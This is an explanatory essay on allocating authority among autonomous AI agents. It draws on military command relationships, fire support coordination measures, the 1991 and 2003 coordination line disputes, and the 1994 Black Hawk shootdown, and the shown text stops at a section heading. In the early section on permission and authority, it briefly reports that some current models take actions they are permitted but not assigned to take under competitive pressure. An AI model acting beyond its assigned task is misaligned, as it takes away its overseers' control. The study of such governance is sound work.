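# Allocating and deconflicting authority among many autonomous AI agents

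## Authority to act, and what goes wrong when it is divided

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools or machines with little step-by-step human direction. Companies now run several such agents on the same computers, accounts and files, and armed forces have begun to buy them for planning and battle management. When several agents can act on the same thing, somebody has to decide which of them may act, who steps in when none of them acts, and which action takes precedence when two conflict. Armed forces have had to settle the same questions for gun batteries, aircraft and ground units for about a century.

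Suppose a company runs its payment page on one server. A deployment agent installs new versions of the software and restarts the server. A security agent looks for intrusions and can shut down a machine that seems compromised. A cost-saving agent shuts down idle machines. At two in the morning traffic is low, so the cost-saving agent stops the server. The deployment agent, halfway through a release, finds the server down and restarts it. After this happens three times, the security agent detects the repeated restarts, a plausible sign of an attack, and cuts the server off from the network. Customers can no longer pay, even though every agent followed its instructions. The company's cloud account lets all three agents start and stop any machine.

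### Permission, authority, delegation and responsibility

Permission is what the technical system will let an agent do, whether or not anyone assigned it the work. Authority is the recognised right to take a given action on a given thing at a given time. In this example, the account settings gave the three agents equal permission over the server, but nobody had settled which of them had authority over it during a release.

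*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) attributes the mismatch between what agents are permitted to do and what they are assigned to do to the way organisations work. Administrators grant permissions by role and rarely revise them, while managers assign work by task, and the tasks change by the hour. An account for automated software builds can cancel any job in a project, although its current task may cover only one. The same mismatch exists for human staff. An engineer who restarts another team's service without being asked has caused an incident, even though the system allowed it. Kanchi writes P for the set of actions the system permits and D for the part of P that an agent's instructions assign to it. An agent violates its assignment when it takes an action that changes something and is in P but not in D. Some current models do this under competitive pressure.

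Because D is a subset of P, this notation leaves out the opposite mismatch, in which a manager assigns work that the agent's permissions do not cover. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) warns about both mismatches, saying that too little authority may encourage a subordinate to exceed their limits and that too much may result in "chaotic, uncoordinated operations".

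Being technically able to take an action is different from having either permission or authority to take it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent instructed to act as a research analyst, which may well be able to compose a valid order to a stockbroker but have no right to place one. The instructions influence what the model proposes, but they are not an enforceable limit. People who use agents seem to make a similar distinction. In the interviews and survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared both whether the settings allowed an action and whether it matched what they had wanted.

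Delegation means assigning another party a task along with the authority to do it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) compares it to a contract that specifies who may act for whom, under what constraints and for what purpose. For the payment server, such a contract might allow the deployment agent to restart the machine for the current release, until four o'clock, on behalf of the head of operations. If those terms had been on record, the cost-saving agent could at least have checked them before it acted.

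Responsibility is the duty to see that the work gets done and to answer for the result. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that delegating means assigning responsibility along with authority, and that current agent software mostly just splits up tasks. In military practice, however, a subordinate who carries out an order acts on the superior's authority, and the superior remains responsible for the mission. So if the head of operations delegates the restart to the deployment agent, the head of operations still has to explain the outage to customers.

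### Overlaps and coverage gaps

An overlap is a state in which two or more parties hold, or believe they hold, authority over the same action or thing. An overlap caused the outage at two in the morning. A coverage gap is a task or area that no party is handling, often because each believes another is responsible. Suppose the payment page depends on a security certificate that must be renewed every year. The deployment agent's instructions classify certificates as a security matter, while the security agent's instructions classify renewal as routine deployment. Neither agent renews the certificate, so it lapses and browsers block the page. An overlap tends to show quickly because the actions collide, but a gap can stay hidden until somebody needs the work that was not done.

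Safety researchers found the same two problems in factories. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) adopts the French ergonomist Jacques Leplat's suggestion that accidents are most likely in boundary areas, where two controllers (people or programs that direct a process) run separate but adjoining processes, and in overlap areas, where two controllers act on the same process.

Leplat describes an iron and steel plant where accidents were frequent at the boundary between the blast furnace and transport departments. A signal that showed transport workers the furnace's state stopped working, and it stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to fix it. Leveson finds the same pattern behind the loss of a Milstar satellite, whose launch vehicle flew with wrong values on a software load tape. Nobody had tested the software with the actual tape because each testing group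 assumed that another was doing so. Leveson also cites the accident researcher Faverge, who suggested that the danger grows with the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common manager. In the Milstar case, the groups' common manager was many levels above them.

Leveson's example of an overlap area is the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore. On approach, the pilot disconnected his flight director, an instrument system that gives steering guidance, and assumed that the copilot would do the same. The copilot left his on. This mismatch put the aircraft into a descent mode in which the automatic throttle did not hold its speed, which contributed to its crash short of the runway. Leveson also cites, through Leplat, a steel industry study which found that 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas of co-activity, though these made up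 only a small share of all areas. The figure is suggestive at best, because it comes secondhand from one industry and a small share of the areas may not be a small share of the work.

Boundary areas, then, mostly lead to omissions, and overlap areas mostly lead to conflicting actions, but some accidents involve both categories. The Bangalore crash happened under shared control, yet it resulted from an omission, a step that one pilot left undone and the other assumed was done. Leveson places the 1994 shootdown of two US Army helicopters by US fighters under both headings. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A task on a boundary needs an owner, while two parties who act on the same thing need a rule about which of them goes first.

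### Command relationships

The standard military answer to both problems is unity of command, the principle that all forces working to one purpose serve under a single responsible commander. That commander can assign whatever lies on a boundary and overrule either side in an overlap. Common doctrine, training and staff procedure provide much of the coordination before any dispute reaches the commander. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe the single commander as a last safeguard for "unity of effort", the looser condition in which everyone's work serves a common objective.

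No commander can direct everything in person, so armed forces divide command into named parts. These are the main ones in U.S. Air Force doctrine.

| Relationship | What it allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control | Organising and employing forces, assigning tasks, setting objectives | Logistics, administration, discipline, internal organisation, unit training |
| Tactical control | Detailed direction of movements and manoeuvres for an assigned task | Reorganising the force; directing its administration and logistics |
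| Support | Receiving aid or protection from another force | Operational or tactical control of the helping force |
| Coordinating authority | Requiring others to consult | Making them agree; the dispute goes to whoever appointed the coordinator |

Operational control includes tactical control. Support, by contrast, sets a priority between commanders without placing one under the other. The supported commander has the main task and the supporting commander helps. The same officer may be supported in one task and supporting in another on the same day. A similar arrangement would fit the payment server. During a release, the deployment agent could be the supported party, so the cost-saving agent would hold off its shutdowns. If there were evidence of an intrusion, the priority could pass to the security agent.

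People can misunderstand their authority even when it is carefully defined. The U.S. Army's *Understanding OPCON* reports that many officers believe operational control (OPCON) entitles them to break up a unit attached to their command, but joint doctrine excludes internal organisation from OPCON. Such a mistake can create overlapping claims to authority even when the orders are correct. To catch misreadings of delegated authority, the U.S. Air Force recommends that subordinates brief their orders back to the commander, though it concedes in a footnote that it had no mechanism for this.

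Armed forces also choose how closely to direct operations. Under what aviators call procedural control, commanders set the rules beforehand, for example by reserving a corridor or altitude band for certain aircraft at certain hours. Under positive control, a controller follows events and gives instructions as they unfold. Civil definitions are narrower than the military use. SKYbrary's *Procedural Control* (2025), an aviation safety reference, defines procedural control as air traffic control that needs no surveillance data, so a human controller still directs traffic, but without radar. The US definition of positive control, reproduced in Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, is the separation of all air traffic within a designated airspace by air traffic control.

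Procedures keep working when the radio fails, but they cover only what their writers foresaw. A live controller can deal with surprises, but has to be able to see the traffic and communicate with it. Military airspace control combines the two methods, according to the U.S. Air Force. Small drones are a problem for both because they are hard to detect. The choice is much the same for software agents. A company can write a rule that nothing may stop a server during a release, or it can require approval for every restart from a supervisor with a current view of the system.

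### How multi-agent systems are built

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a generic design for an agentic AI system. Its core is a large language model, which interprets requests and selects actions. Software around the model adds a memory, a set of tools (programs, databases and outside services that the model can call) and a loop that feeds each result into the next step. An orchestrator, which is itself an agent or a program, divides a goal into tasks and assigns them to subagents, which may be further instances of the same system. The subagents report back in natural language, and the orchestrator combines their results. Subagents often use the same tools and files, which is how several of them can end up acting on the same server.

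Richard and colleagues warn that a system of this kind "exercises whatever authority its tools enable", whether or not a commander has authorised it. In the terms used above, permission has taken the place of authority. They also describe a hypothetical planning system in which one subagent works on supplies, another on strike options and a third on intelligence collection. Each returns a sound plan, but the plans assume different timetables and different positions for the same forces. Testing each subagent separately would not reveal the fault, which appears only when the orchestrator combines the plans. Staff officers used to combine the plans themselves, and would have checked one another's assumptions as they did so.

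Agents can also work as peers, without an orchestrator, and coordinate by exchanging messages. This scales badly because n agents form n(n−1)/2 pairs, and any pair may have something to resolve. Five agents form 10 pairs, and 50 agents form 1,225. If each of the 50 tells all the others about one change of plan, they send 2,450 messages in total, and each agent has 49 to read. The number of pairs also understates the difficulty, because some conflicts arise only among three or more agents. For example, if three agents each need 40 per cent of a server's memory, any two fit but all three do not. Fifty agents form 19,600 possible trios.

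One orchestrator over 50 agents cuts the links to 50, but every message must then pass through the orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of span of control from the study of organisations. A manager can effectively oversee only a limited number of workers, and the limit depends on the task. The usual response is to add a middle layer, which still keeps communication low. Ten lead agents with five subagents each need only 60 links. But a message between subagents in different groups must go through both leads and the orchestrator, crossing four links instead of one. The two subagents are also two levels below their nearest common superior, the distance that Faverge associated with accidents at boundaries.

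### Soldiers and software agents

The military comparison is useful because armed forces have written down their rules for dividing authority, and investigated what happened when those rules failed, in more detail than anyone has yet done for AI agents. But the comparison is doubtful in several respects. Soldiers can predict one another because they share doctrine and training, as Madison and colleagues point out, and a commander can ask a soldier to explain a decision, while the workings of an AI system may stay opaque. Soldiers can also be punished. Australian doctrine, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* by Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), lists accountability among the things a commander has, and it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a program. Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" when they ask whether machines can meet several principles of mission command,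 the practice of stating an aim and trusting subordinates with the method. Agents can also be copied in any number and act within milliseconds, so a conflict may be over before a human supervisor has read the first alert. The people in charge of agents do have one advantage over a general, which is that they can withdraw an agent's permissions outright, while an army cannot do the same to a soldier who is already armed.

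## Boundaries and fire support coordination measures

Armies use maps to settle in advance most questions about when artillery needs permission to fire. A battery that had to ask before every shell would often fire too late to help, but if it never asked, it would eventually hit its own side. A fire support coordination measure is a line or area on the map that determines who may fire into it and with whose agreement. Permissive measures remove the need to coordinate before firing, while restrictive measures require coordination or forbid fire altogether.

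*Joint Fire Support* (US Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2019) defines the fire support coordination measures that the American services share. It warns, for most of the permissive measures, that they do not authorize indiscriminate fire. The shooter still needs a lawful target and must obey the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force.

### Unit boundaries

A boundary is the line between the areas of two neighbouring units. Any commander who holds an area can divide it among subordinates, and every service must respect the new boundaries. A unit may fire and move inside its own boundaries without consulting its neighbours. It normally needs a neighbour's agreement to fire across a boundary, even for smoke and flares if they would affect the neighbour. In an emergency, a commander may fire across a boundary at a positively identified enemy without this agreement, but someone should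 be watching where the fire lands.

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Fire Support Planning II*, a handout for new officers, describes the boundary as the most basic measure, permissive inside the area and restrictive at its edge. Planners draw boundaries along recognisable terrain and put each important hill or approach road wholly inside one unit's area to prevent overlap. Where two areas do not touch, the higher headquarters is responsible for the ground between them.

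### Permissive and restrictive measures

The other measures adjust what boundaries allow. Some let a shooter fire into areas where it would otherwise have to ask first, and others bar fire into areas it could otherwise hit freely.

| Measure | Who usually sets it | Whom it binds | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated fire line | A brigade or division | Guns, mortars, rockets and other surface weapons | Beyond the line: nothing from the owner of the ground |
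| Fire support coordination line | The land or amphibious commander | Every weapon aimed at a surface target | Short of the line: aircraft need the land commander's agreement. Beyond it: notice, or more |
| Free-fire area | The commander with authority over the area, usually a division or higher | Every weapon | Nothing |
| Kill box | The land, air or maritime commander whom the others are supporting | Aircraft and, in some types, surface weapons | Nothing from those taking part; everyone else stays out |
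| No-fire area | A unit of any size | Every weapon and its effects | No fire, with two exceptions |
| Restrictive fire area | A battalion or higher | Any fire that exceeds the stated limits | Agreement of the headquarters that set it |
| Restrictive fire line | The commander over two converging forces | Both forces | Agreement of the force on the other side |

A brigade puts its coordinated fire line as close to its own troops as it can without hampering their movement. Gunners can fire beyond the line without getting clearance for the ground, but they must still clear the airspace their shells will pass through.

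The fire support coordination line is harder to define, because official descriptions differ on how much a shooter must coordinate with others when firing beyond it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that land and maritime commanders cannot fire beyond the line without coordinating with the commanders affected, yet a diagram in the same manual asks attackers only to inform them. Marine lieutenants learn that they need no coordination with the ground commander there. In 2003 the US Army's Third Infantry Division took the manual then in force to mean that its commander could refuse air strikes beyond the line if they did not fit his priorities. The Joint Chiefs' manual does say clearly that the line is not a boundary, and the land commander who sets it remains responsible for coordinating operations on both sides, out to the edge of his area.

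A kill box is an area on the ground and the air above it in which aircraft may attack surface targets without further coordination or a controller to direct the final attack. It is permissive for those aircraft but restrictive for other aircraft and ground units, which must keep out.

No-fire areas usually protect civilians. The headquarters that set one can approve individual fire missions into it, and a unit attacked from inside it may return fire with the minimum force needed. A restrictive fire area is less strict. A commander with a reconnaissance patrol in a valley, for example, might ban only cluster munitions there. A restrictive fire line lies between two converging friendly forces. If one is stationary, the line usually runs close to it, so that the moving force has more room to fire.

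### Airspace measures

The airspace control authority, the officer who manages airspace for the whole force, approves most airspace measures and publishes them in an airspace control order. An air corridor is a route on which friendly forces should not fire at friendly aircraft. A restricted operations zone reserves airspace for one activity, such as refuelling, and others need the owner's agreement to enter. A no-fly area is closed to all aircraft without specific authorisation. A coordinating altitude divides the airspace into layers under different controllers, and anyone who flies or fires across it must coordinate first.

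An airspace coordination area is a block of air in which aircraft are reasonably safe from their own side's artillery. The airspace control authority sets formal areas. A battalion can approve an informal one by agreeing to keep guns and aircraft apart in time, distance or height. Large areas restrict other units. A StrategyPage account of the 2003 campaign describes informal areas so large that one brigade's aircraft could stop another brigade's guns from firing.

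The Third Infantry Division had a similar complaint about missile launchers. V Corps, its superior headquarters, made planners reserve a block of airspace 7 kilometres square and 60,000 feet high around each launch position, whether or not anyone was about to fire. Helicopter routes had to go around these blocks. The division recommended smaller blocks that would take effect shortly before a launch and end after it.

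Even specialists have misunderstood these rules. Roberts, Shafer and Pope (2022), in *Coordination Measures*, recall that for years they wrongly believed a restricted operations zone protected an orbiting aircraft from artillery as well as from other aircraft. They also found that some official publications classed as fire support measures what others classed as airspace measures, and that the list of coordination measures had grown to 168 usages. A working group cut the list to 97 in 2010. It also agreed on five basic airspace measures that would bind everyone who uses the air, including gunners.

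### The measures as one decision procedure

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define each measure separately and do not specify a sequence for applying them. The sequence below fits their definitions. It uses the shooter, the weapon, the target's location and the time to give one of four answers: fire, inform, coordinate or forbidden. It assumes the target is lawful.

1. Ignore every measure that will not be in force when the round lands.
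2. If the target or the weapon's effects fall in a no-fire area, the answer is forbidden, unless one of the two exceptions applies.
3. If the shot crosses a restrictive fire line or exceeds the limits of a restrictive fire area, coordinate with the other force or with the headquarters that set the limits.
4. If the target is in a free-fire area, or in an open kill box that admits this weapon, fire.
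5. If the target is beyond the fire support coordination line, inform the commanders affected (or, on the stricter reading, coordinate with them).
6. If the shooter is an aircraft, coordinate with the land commander.
7. If the target is beyond a coordinated fire line that covers the ground it stands on, fire.
8. If the target is inside the shooter's own boundary, fire. If it is not, coordinate with the owner of the ground.

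The shooter then compares the weapon's path with the airspace measures. If they conflict, "fire" or "inform" becomes "coordinate". The restrictive steps have to come first because if steps 2 and 4 changed places, a hospital inside a free-fire area would lose its protection.

Suppose West Brigade and East Brigade, of the same division, are side by side, facing north. A coordinated fire line runs 5 kilometres ahead of them and the fire support coordination line 30 kilometres ahead. At ten past two, West's howitzer crews find an enemy mortar 8 kilometres away in their own area. Step 7 gives "fire", but the shells would pass through an informal airspace coordination area where two jets are working until half past two, so the answer becomes "coordinate". After half past two, the crews can fire without asking.

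The second target is a column of vehicles 12 kilometres ahead, beyond the coordinated fire line but inside East's boundary. If the division drew the line, it covers both brigades' ground, and West may fire without coordinating with East. If West drew it for itself, it doesn't apply on East's ground, and West must coordinate. The manual is easy to misread because it defines the line as applying only within the boundaries of the headquarters that set it, while its passage on boundaries lets units fire across them at targets beyond such a line. The two passages are consistent if a permissive line is a waiver of consent, since a headquarters can waive only its own consent and that of the units under it. A pilot attacking the same column would have to coordinate in either case, because the line covers only surface weapons.

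The third target is a group of fuel trucks parked 45 kilometres ahead, beyond the fire support coordination line and 400 metres from a hospital with a no-fire area around it. A rocket that scatters small bombs over a wide area is forbidden, because some would fall among the patients. The answer is "inform" for a guided rocket with a single warhead, whose effects stay outside the protected area.

### The dispute over the line in 1991

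Moving the fire support coordination line further out gives the land commander control of more ground and shrinks the area the air force can attack without asking. Laughbaum (1999), in *Synchronizing Airpower and Firepower in the Deep Battle*, traces how the US Army and Air Force came to disagree about where to put it. Army commanders traditionally put the line 10 to 20 kilometres ahead of their troops, at the limit of their artillery, and both services treated it as an unofficial border. In the 1980s the Army bought attack helicopters and missiles that could reach well past it. By 1989 Army doctrine for a corps, a formation of several divisions, put the line beyond the area where the corps meant to fight, while the Air Force still wanted it close to the troops.

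In the Gulf War the air commander, General Horner, used the line, a permissive measure, as a restrictive one, partly to keep Army missiles from hitting his aircraft. The Army could fire beyond it only if the mission was in the daily air tasking order or his headquarters cleared it. Clearance typically took thirty minutes to two hours. Zook (1992), in *The Fire Support Coordination Line*, quotes an officer whose rocket battalion had eight targets in range, waited more than an hour and received clearance for two. In a post-war survey that Zook cites, however, most of the 422 Army respondents thought that control measures in general had ensured cooperation, and only 49 found them too restrictive.

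The most damaging episode came on 27 February 1991, as Iraqi units fled Kuwait. In Laughbaum's account, two American corps each moved the line outward on their own initiative. VII Corps put it past the coastal highway, about 80 kilometres ahead of its leading troops, to prepare for a pursuit, but its ground attack then stalled. XVIII Airborne Corps moved its line north of the Euphrates, where it had no troops and no plan to send any, so that its helicopters could attack a crowded causeway without coming under Horner's control. Aircraft could attack short of the line only if a forward air controller guided them onto the target, and no controllers were available near the causeway. The air staff appealed to the theatre commander, General Schwarzkopf, who moved the northern line back after 15 hours.

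Zook instead blames Horner. He writes that VII Corps planners frantically requested aircraft to attack the retreating units but could not get them because Horner had moved the line out. Zook says Horner wanted to end the confusion of four corps each moving their own lines. Laughbaum and Zook may be describing successive moves, since Zook dates Horner's theatre-wide line to that evening. They also had different loyalties and sources. Laughbaum, an Air Force pilot, drew on the Air Force's survey of the war, while Zook, an Army artillery officer, interviewed the VII Corps operations chief.

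They agree on how a measure meant to prevent accidents produced a coverage gap. The land commanders held authority over a strip of ground that most of their weapons could not reach, and the aircraft that could reach it needed a controller who was not there. *Joint Fire Drill* (1998), an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, made the same complaint seven years later. It is much less certain how many Iraqi troops escaped because of the line. Zook repeats a news magazine's estimate that 50 to 60 per cent of the Republican Guard divisions, Iraq's elite, got away with their equipment. But offensive operations ended at eight the next morning, and the stalled ground attack must have let some of them escape as well.

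Zook's comparison of unit logs shows that units often did not know where the line was. On 24 February the artillery of the 3rd Armored Division logged a new line almost three hours after it took effect. Two days later the division received another more than four hours late. The corps order, the corps log and the reports of two divisions conflict so badly about one line on 25 February that Zook could not establish where it ran. An Army staff cell found that the corps's two command posts were both changing the line without telling each other, which may partly explain the confusion.

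### The dispute in 2003

Twelve years later the argument also arose within the Army. The Third Infantry Division expected a line 30 to 40 kilometres out, at the limit of its artillery, but got one about 140 kilometres out. V Corps had missiles and attack helicopters that could reach far beyond the division's guns, so it seldom accepted the division's proposals for closer lines. The air component planned its own attacks beyond the line, and the ground between the reach of the division's guns and the line became what the division called a dead space. This time an Army division was asking for what the Air Force had wanted in 1991, which suggests that a headquarters' position in the argument depends more on how far its weapons can reach than on which service it belongs to.

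V Corps filled the space with aircraft that it directed itself. The division objected that the corps had never defined this practice in more detail than a presentation slide, and that the corps often attacked targets in the division's area without clearing them. *Joint Fires as They Were Meant to Be*, a paper on V Corps and its air controllers, however, calls the practice uniquely successful at hitting valid targets and avoiding fratricide (attacks on one's own side).

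The division's own report partly supports the corps. According to the report, the corps used drones to find moving targets quickly, while the air component needed 72 to 96 hours from nomination to attack and once struck 200 empty vehicle shelters. Moving the line closer would have put the dead space under a targeting process that the division itself judged unsuccessful in this war. This could have settled who had authority over the ground, but it would not have made the attacks any faster.

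The fire support coordination line also created a danger because it moved with the daily air tasking order, while the division covered 350 kilometres in 48 hours. Twice the division's coordinated fire line, which should lie nearer to the troops, ended up beyond the fire support coordination line. The division thought that this could easily have led to fratricide among its forward units, since aircraft had far more freedom to attack beyond the fire support coordination line. But if that line had moved with the troops, a pilot who took off to attack a target beyond it might have arrived to find the target inside it. The division suggested that pilots check in on the way with a control aircraft, which could pass them to a ground unit if the line had moved.

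### The Marines' second line and the kill box

The Marines, who bring their own aircraft, normally want the fire support coordination line close, so that their artillery covers the ground short of it and their pilots can attack freely beyond it. But in many operations the joint force commander controls the line and may put it far beyond the range of Marine artillery. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the result as a sanctuary for the enemy, much like the dead space in front of the Third Infantry Division.

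The Marines address this with a second line inside the first, called the battlefield coordination line. Between the two, Marine aircraft may attack surface targets without asking permission from the ground commander who owns the area. Marine artillery may also fire there, even into a neighbouring Marine unit's zone, as long as its shells stay out of the airspace set aside for the aircraft. This adds a branch to the decision procedure, for Marine weapons only, that returns "fire" before step 6.

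The Third Infantry Division urged the Army to adopt the line. In the Marine Corps, one commander is in charge of both the aircraft and the guns, so he can waive the ground commander's consent and order the pilots to respect the result. An Army corps that drew the same line would still need the Air Force to agree.

Kill boxes address the problem one piece of ground at a time. *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) describes the boxes of 1991 as map squares about 30 nautical miles long, which the air component used beyond the fire support coordination line to keep its own aircraft apart. In 2003 planners could split each square into nine. US Central Command, which ran the war, closed boxes short of the line to air attack by default unless the land component opened them, and left boxes beyond the line open unless the land component closed them. Aircraft could fly through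 a closed box but could attack there only under a controller's direction.

With these defaults, a commander can admit aircraft to one square without moving a line that runs across the whole front. If Schwarzkopf's forces had worked this way in 1991, a land commander could have opened the square around the causeway and left the rest closed. The method works only if people use it, though. The Third Infantry Division reported that V Corps repeatedly attacked targets in the division's area without asking for boxes to be opened.

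The name also caused trouble because planners in 2003 called every square on the theatre map a kill box, so a controller might send an aircraft to a "kill box" to refuel. A manual published in 2005 separated the boxes from the map grid and defined two types: blue boxes, which are for aircraft alone, and purple boxes, which also allow artillery fire, usually with the aircraft above a set altitude and the shells below it.

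Nobody noticed until 2020 that the software could not handle these rules. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) reports that the system that produces the airspace control order was limited to a message format based on 2003 doctrine, which had no code for a kill box used as a fire support measure. The manual's writers had assumed that programmers would add one. As a result, the 2014 and 2018 editions contained many instructions that nobody could carry out in the systems they had, and units in the field invented workarounds. A 2021 test produced a standard way to express kill boxes in the old format, but staff still track by hand which boxes are open.

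### Translating the measures for software agents

A codebase or cloud account can have the same kind of map, in which each folder, server and database has an owner, a default rule for outsiders, a list of protected items and an expiry time for each special rule. In a codebase where each folder belongs to one coding agent, for example, the boundary rule is that an agent edits its own folder freely and asks before editing another agent's.

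A coordinated fire line then becomes a standing waiver. The owner of the billing folder might declare that any coding agent may change the folder's tests and documentation without asking until six o'clock on Friday. Only the owner, or an orchestrator above both agents, can issue this waiver, as West Brigade cannot waive East's consent. The waiver covers only edits, just as the military line covers only surface weapons, so an agent that deploys software still has to ask. The editing agent also needs something like airspace clearance, because its change has to pass through a shared build system, where it can collide with changes from other folders.

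A no-fire area would suit the customer database behind the payment page in the earlier example. No agent may stop, delete or reconfigure the database, or take any action elsewhere that affects it. The owner can approve exceptions, one named action at a time. If the security agent detects an attack coming through the database, it may take the smallest step that stops the attack, such as blocking a single account, but may not cut off the whole machine.

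The clause about effects is the hardest to apply to software. The Marine handout gives a howitzer shell a casualty radius of 50 metres, so a gunner can draw a circle and see whether it touches the protected area. In software, physical distance matters very little. An agent that deletes an encryption key that looks unused can make a database on another continent unreadable, and one that edits a shared library can break every program that loads it. The rule would have to be based on dependencies, which requires a record of what relies on what, and such records are rarely complete. A cautious version would protect every recorded dependency and require agents to ask before deleting anything whose users are unknown.

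Software maps also go out of date without anyone noticing. Soldiers can at least see when they have driven past a line, but if an agent creates thirty servers overnight, none of them appears on the map until somebody adds it. A sensible default, borrowed from the military rule for ground between areas, is that any unlisted resource belongs to the orchestrator or to a named person. Expiry times remove waivers that are no longer needed, but they would not have helped the Third Infantry Division, whose line was still officially in force when the troops passed it. For agents, it may be safer to end a waiver when an event occurs, such as the completion of a release, and to keep an expiry time as a backup.

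Agents have one clear advantage over the units in Zook's logs, because they can all check a single current copy of the map when they act instead of waiting hours for a message, and a program outside the agents can enforce it. That program must be able to express the rules, or the company will repeat the history of the kill box manual. Many permission settings can only allow or refuse an action. With those settings, "inform" and "coordinate" need a separate channel, and the company must decide whether silence from the owner counts as consent.

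Permissive measures are worth their risk mainly because asking for clearance is slow. When clearance took up to two hours, gunners lost their targets while they waited. Two agents might settle the same question in a second, so a company can require them to ask more often than an army could, except where a person has to give the answer. The company should also check that each owner can act on what it owns. If the only agent with authority over a failing server lacks permission to restart it, and all other agents must defer to that agent, the server is in the same position as the strip of ground short of the line in 1991.

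## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The sky was clear, and controllers in a radar aircraft had spoken to both flights that morning. Airspace rules should also have kept the flights apart, since fighters had to stay above 10,000 feet and helicopters below 400. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, cites an Air Force official who said there were over 130 separate mistakes. Many concerned who had authority over the helicopters or who was supposed to know about them.

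### The control structure

Operation Provide Comfort began in April 1991 to protect Kurds in northern Iraq from the Iraqi government. The United States and its partners closed the airspace north of the 36th parallel to Iraqi aircraft. They also set up a smaller security zone inside this no-fly zone and barred Iraqi troops from it.

A combined task force at Incirlik, in Turkey, ran the operation. Its air component had operational control of the Air Force's aircraft and tactical control of all aircraft in the no-fly zone. The Army's Military Coordination Center, in the Iraqi village of Zakhu near the Turkish border, had operational control of the Black Hawks. The Army therefore chose the helicopters' missions, while the air component could direct their movements in the zone. The task force commander was the lowest-ranking officer with authority over both organisations.

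The air component directed each day's flying through a mission director on the ground and an officer aboard an AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System), a converted airliner with a large radar. This officer, called the command officer here, could stop an attack, and pilots had to report any unidentified aircraft to him. Also on the AWACS, an enroute controller handled aircraft flying to and from the no-fly zone, and a zone controller handled aircraft inside it. A senior director supervised both controllers. A surveillance officer led the team that identified unknown aircraft.

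### The morning of 14 April

The local times below follow the official timeline that Leveson reproduces.

| Time | In the air | On the AWACS |
|---|---|---|
| About 9:20 | The helicopters enter the no-fly zone and land at Zakhu | The enroute controller labels their track, which fades when they land |
| Just before 10:00 | The helicopters leave for Irbil, a town deep in the zone | The enroute controller resumes tracking |
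| Soon after 10:10 | The helicopters fly into mountains, which block their signals | The surveillance officer marks their last position with an arrow on the senior director's screen. He does not respond, and it disappears after a minute |
| 10:15 | The lead F-15 pilot checks in | The command officer tells him that nothing relevant has changed since the briefing |
| 10:20 | The fighters enter the zone | Nobody mentions the helicopters. A minute later the enroute controller removes their symbol |
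| 10:22 | The lead pilot reports a low, slow radar contact | A controller answers that he has nothing there |
| 10:25 | The lead pilot reports it again | A controller confirms a radar return but does not say that it might be friendly |
| 10:30 | Each fighter fires one missile | No controller has intervened |

The pilots tried to identify the helicopters electronically and then by eye. An F-15 can send a coded query that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. The lead pilot got no answer in the general mode and a friendly reply that lasted about a second in the encrypted mode. He then flew past at more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to one side, and looked at the helicopters for three or four seconds. He took them for Hinds, Russian-built attack helicopters used by Iraq and also by Turkey, a member of the coalition. When investigators had other pilots repeat the pass,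 those pilots could not identify the Black Hawks or see any of the six American flags on each.

### Two controllers and no handover

The enroute controller was supposed to hand each aircraft over to the zone controller when it entered the zone, but in practice he kept the helicopters. They usually flew only a few miles in, to Zakhu, and AWACS crews saw little point in two handovers within minutes. This worked until the helicopters went on to Irbil. The zone controller, who was on his first tour, had never spoken to them. The enroute controller had, but he thought they were still near the border. The Army pilots had given him their route in code names, "Whiskey" to "Lima", and he did not know which town Lima was.

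Responsibility for unknown aircraft was just as unclear. The surveillance officer testified that her team covered the area south of the 36th parallel, which left the no-fly zone to the controllers. The controllers thought her team identified unknown aircraft everywhere, and Air Force regulations supported their view for the no-fly zone. The officer in charge of the mission crew testified that nobody was specifically assigned to monitor helicopters there. In the terms used earlier, the border was a boundary area and the zone itself was an overlap area.

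Two instructors were aboard to explain local practice to the crew, who were flying together for the first time, but one was taking a break and the other was asleep. Leveson doubts the instructors would have made much difference, because local practice was to keep the helicopters with the enroute controller. The command officer had the authority to stop an attack but little of the information he needed to use that authority. He assumed that the Black Hawks had landed in the security zone, and he testified that he could not read the symbols on his radar screen.

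### The wrong frequency and the wrong code

The helicopters stayed on the enroute radio frequency, so they could not hear the fighters talking about them. Leveson, drawing on a book by Joan Piper, the mother of one of the victims, reports that the Army pilots had instructions to do this. The task force's commander testified that his staff had described the practice to him as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' jam-resistant radios. F-15 pilots were supposed to switch to an ordinary radio mode for certain types of aircraft, but the list left out the Black Hawk, so the two flights could not have talked even on the same frequency. Six months before the shootdown, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking radars onto them and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters, but they got new radios only after the shootdown.

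The helicopters were using the wrong identification code for a different reason. About two years before, someone on the air component's staff had introduced a separate code for use inside the zone and announced it in the daily air tasking order, but the electronic copy the Army received never included the change. AWACS crews could see that the code was wrong, but nobody corrected the helicopters.

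However, the wrong code probably did not cause the shootdown. The Air Force's Accident Investigation Board blamed the code for the missing reply to the general query. GAO rejects this, citing a later Air Force analysis that found the fighter pilots' equipment should have shown a reply regardless of the code, given the settings they described. The AWACS was receiving friendly replies from the helicopters at the same time. Nobody has established why the encrypted mode failed.

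### An exception and two schedules

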